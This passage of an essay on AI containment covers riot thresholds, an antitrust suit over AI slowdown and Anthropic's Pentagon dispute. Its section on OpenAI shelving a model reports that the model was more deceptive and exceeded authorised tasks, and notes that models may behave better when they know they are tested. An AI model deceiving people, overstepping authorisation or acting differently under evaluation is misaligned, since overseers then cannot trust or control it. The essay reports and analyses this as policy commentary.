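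Few of these outcomes would count as containment. The screenwriters' strike of 2023 counts, on a small scale, because it produced a contract with rules about AI that the two sides can renegotiate. The textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812 stopped some of them for a while, but Parliament responded by making machine-breaking punishable by death, and the factories kept spreading. A revolution that destroyed the data centres would limit AI, but it might leave no institution able to revise the limits.

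Resistance is also hard to rely on because small differences can decide whether it happens. Jedlička cites the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who in 1978 described a crowd of 100 people who would each join a riot once enough others had. One person would start alone, another would join after seeing one rioter, another after seeing two, and so on up to someone who would wait for 99. Each new rioter brings in the next, until all 100 are rioting. But if the person who needed to see one rioter needs to see two instead, the first person riots alone. A survey of opinions would show almost no difference between the two crowds.

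The possibility of resistance is a good reason to doubt any forecast that humanity will lose influence smoothly and everywhere. But it is much less useful to a government for planning than a law or a regulator. Jedlička himself warns against survivorship bias, the error of trusting our luck because our ancestors' societies survived earlier upheavals.

### OpenAI shelves a model

In late September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that people had authorised.

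OpenAI held back a finished product even though it had powerful rivals, and the model couldn't reach customers without its cooperation. This is good evidence against the idea that competition always forces companies to release whatever they have. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company also says that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

But the delay was short. OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision doesn't show what the company would have done if a solution had taken two years and its rivals had carried on. OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results. It could lower the standard next time, and people outside the company might not be able to stop it. The tests might also miss the problem, because some models behave better if they know they are being tested.

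### A lawsuit against slowing down

A company that wanted a longer pause would prefer its rivals to pause too. On 18 September 2026, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work didn't need to wait for an exemption.

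The subscribers may well lose, because executives can publicly favour the same policy without having made an agreement with each other. Even so, the threat of a lawsuit gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep its staff out of talks with competitors. The company boards in Critch's story faced the same obstacle.

Antitrust law exists for a good reason. Four companies that agreed to slow down could also cut research spending and charge more for their existing products, while describing all of this as caution. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. Such guidance could clarify, for example, that companies may share safety test results but may not agree on release dates.

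The case suggests that participants in a network may not be able to simply withhold their cooperation together. It is less of an obstacle to governments. If Congress required every developer to meet the same safety standard before a release, the companies could comply without making an agreement with one another. By making voluntary coordination riskier, the lawsuit gives companies that want a slowdown more reason to ask for regulation.

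### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the third case, a company tried to set limits on a government. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), from The Next Web, reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September and Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October.

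According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In the argument for containment, this kind of influence is a safeguard, because a supplier that the military depends on can refuse to help with something dangerous. The Pentagon saw the same dependence as a weakness, so it acted against the supplier. Powerful customers will often have this option. Refusing may work once, and then encourage the customer to find a supplier that won't refuse.

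The government has a serious argument that in a democracy, elected officials should decide how the armed forces defend the country, and that a private company that can restrict its software has a power no voter gave it. If containment means control by public institutions, the Pentagon can claim to be one. But it used its authority to reject Anthropic's proposed limits on AI, which would have protected citizens from their own government as well as from machines.

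The courts were also divided. In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. The appeals court's decision still stood in mid-November. The case leaves little doubt that American institutions can put great pressure on an AI company. Whether that pressure leads to tighter or looser limits depends on which institution prevails. Other developers now have reason to think they could lose the military's business if they ask it for restrictions.
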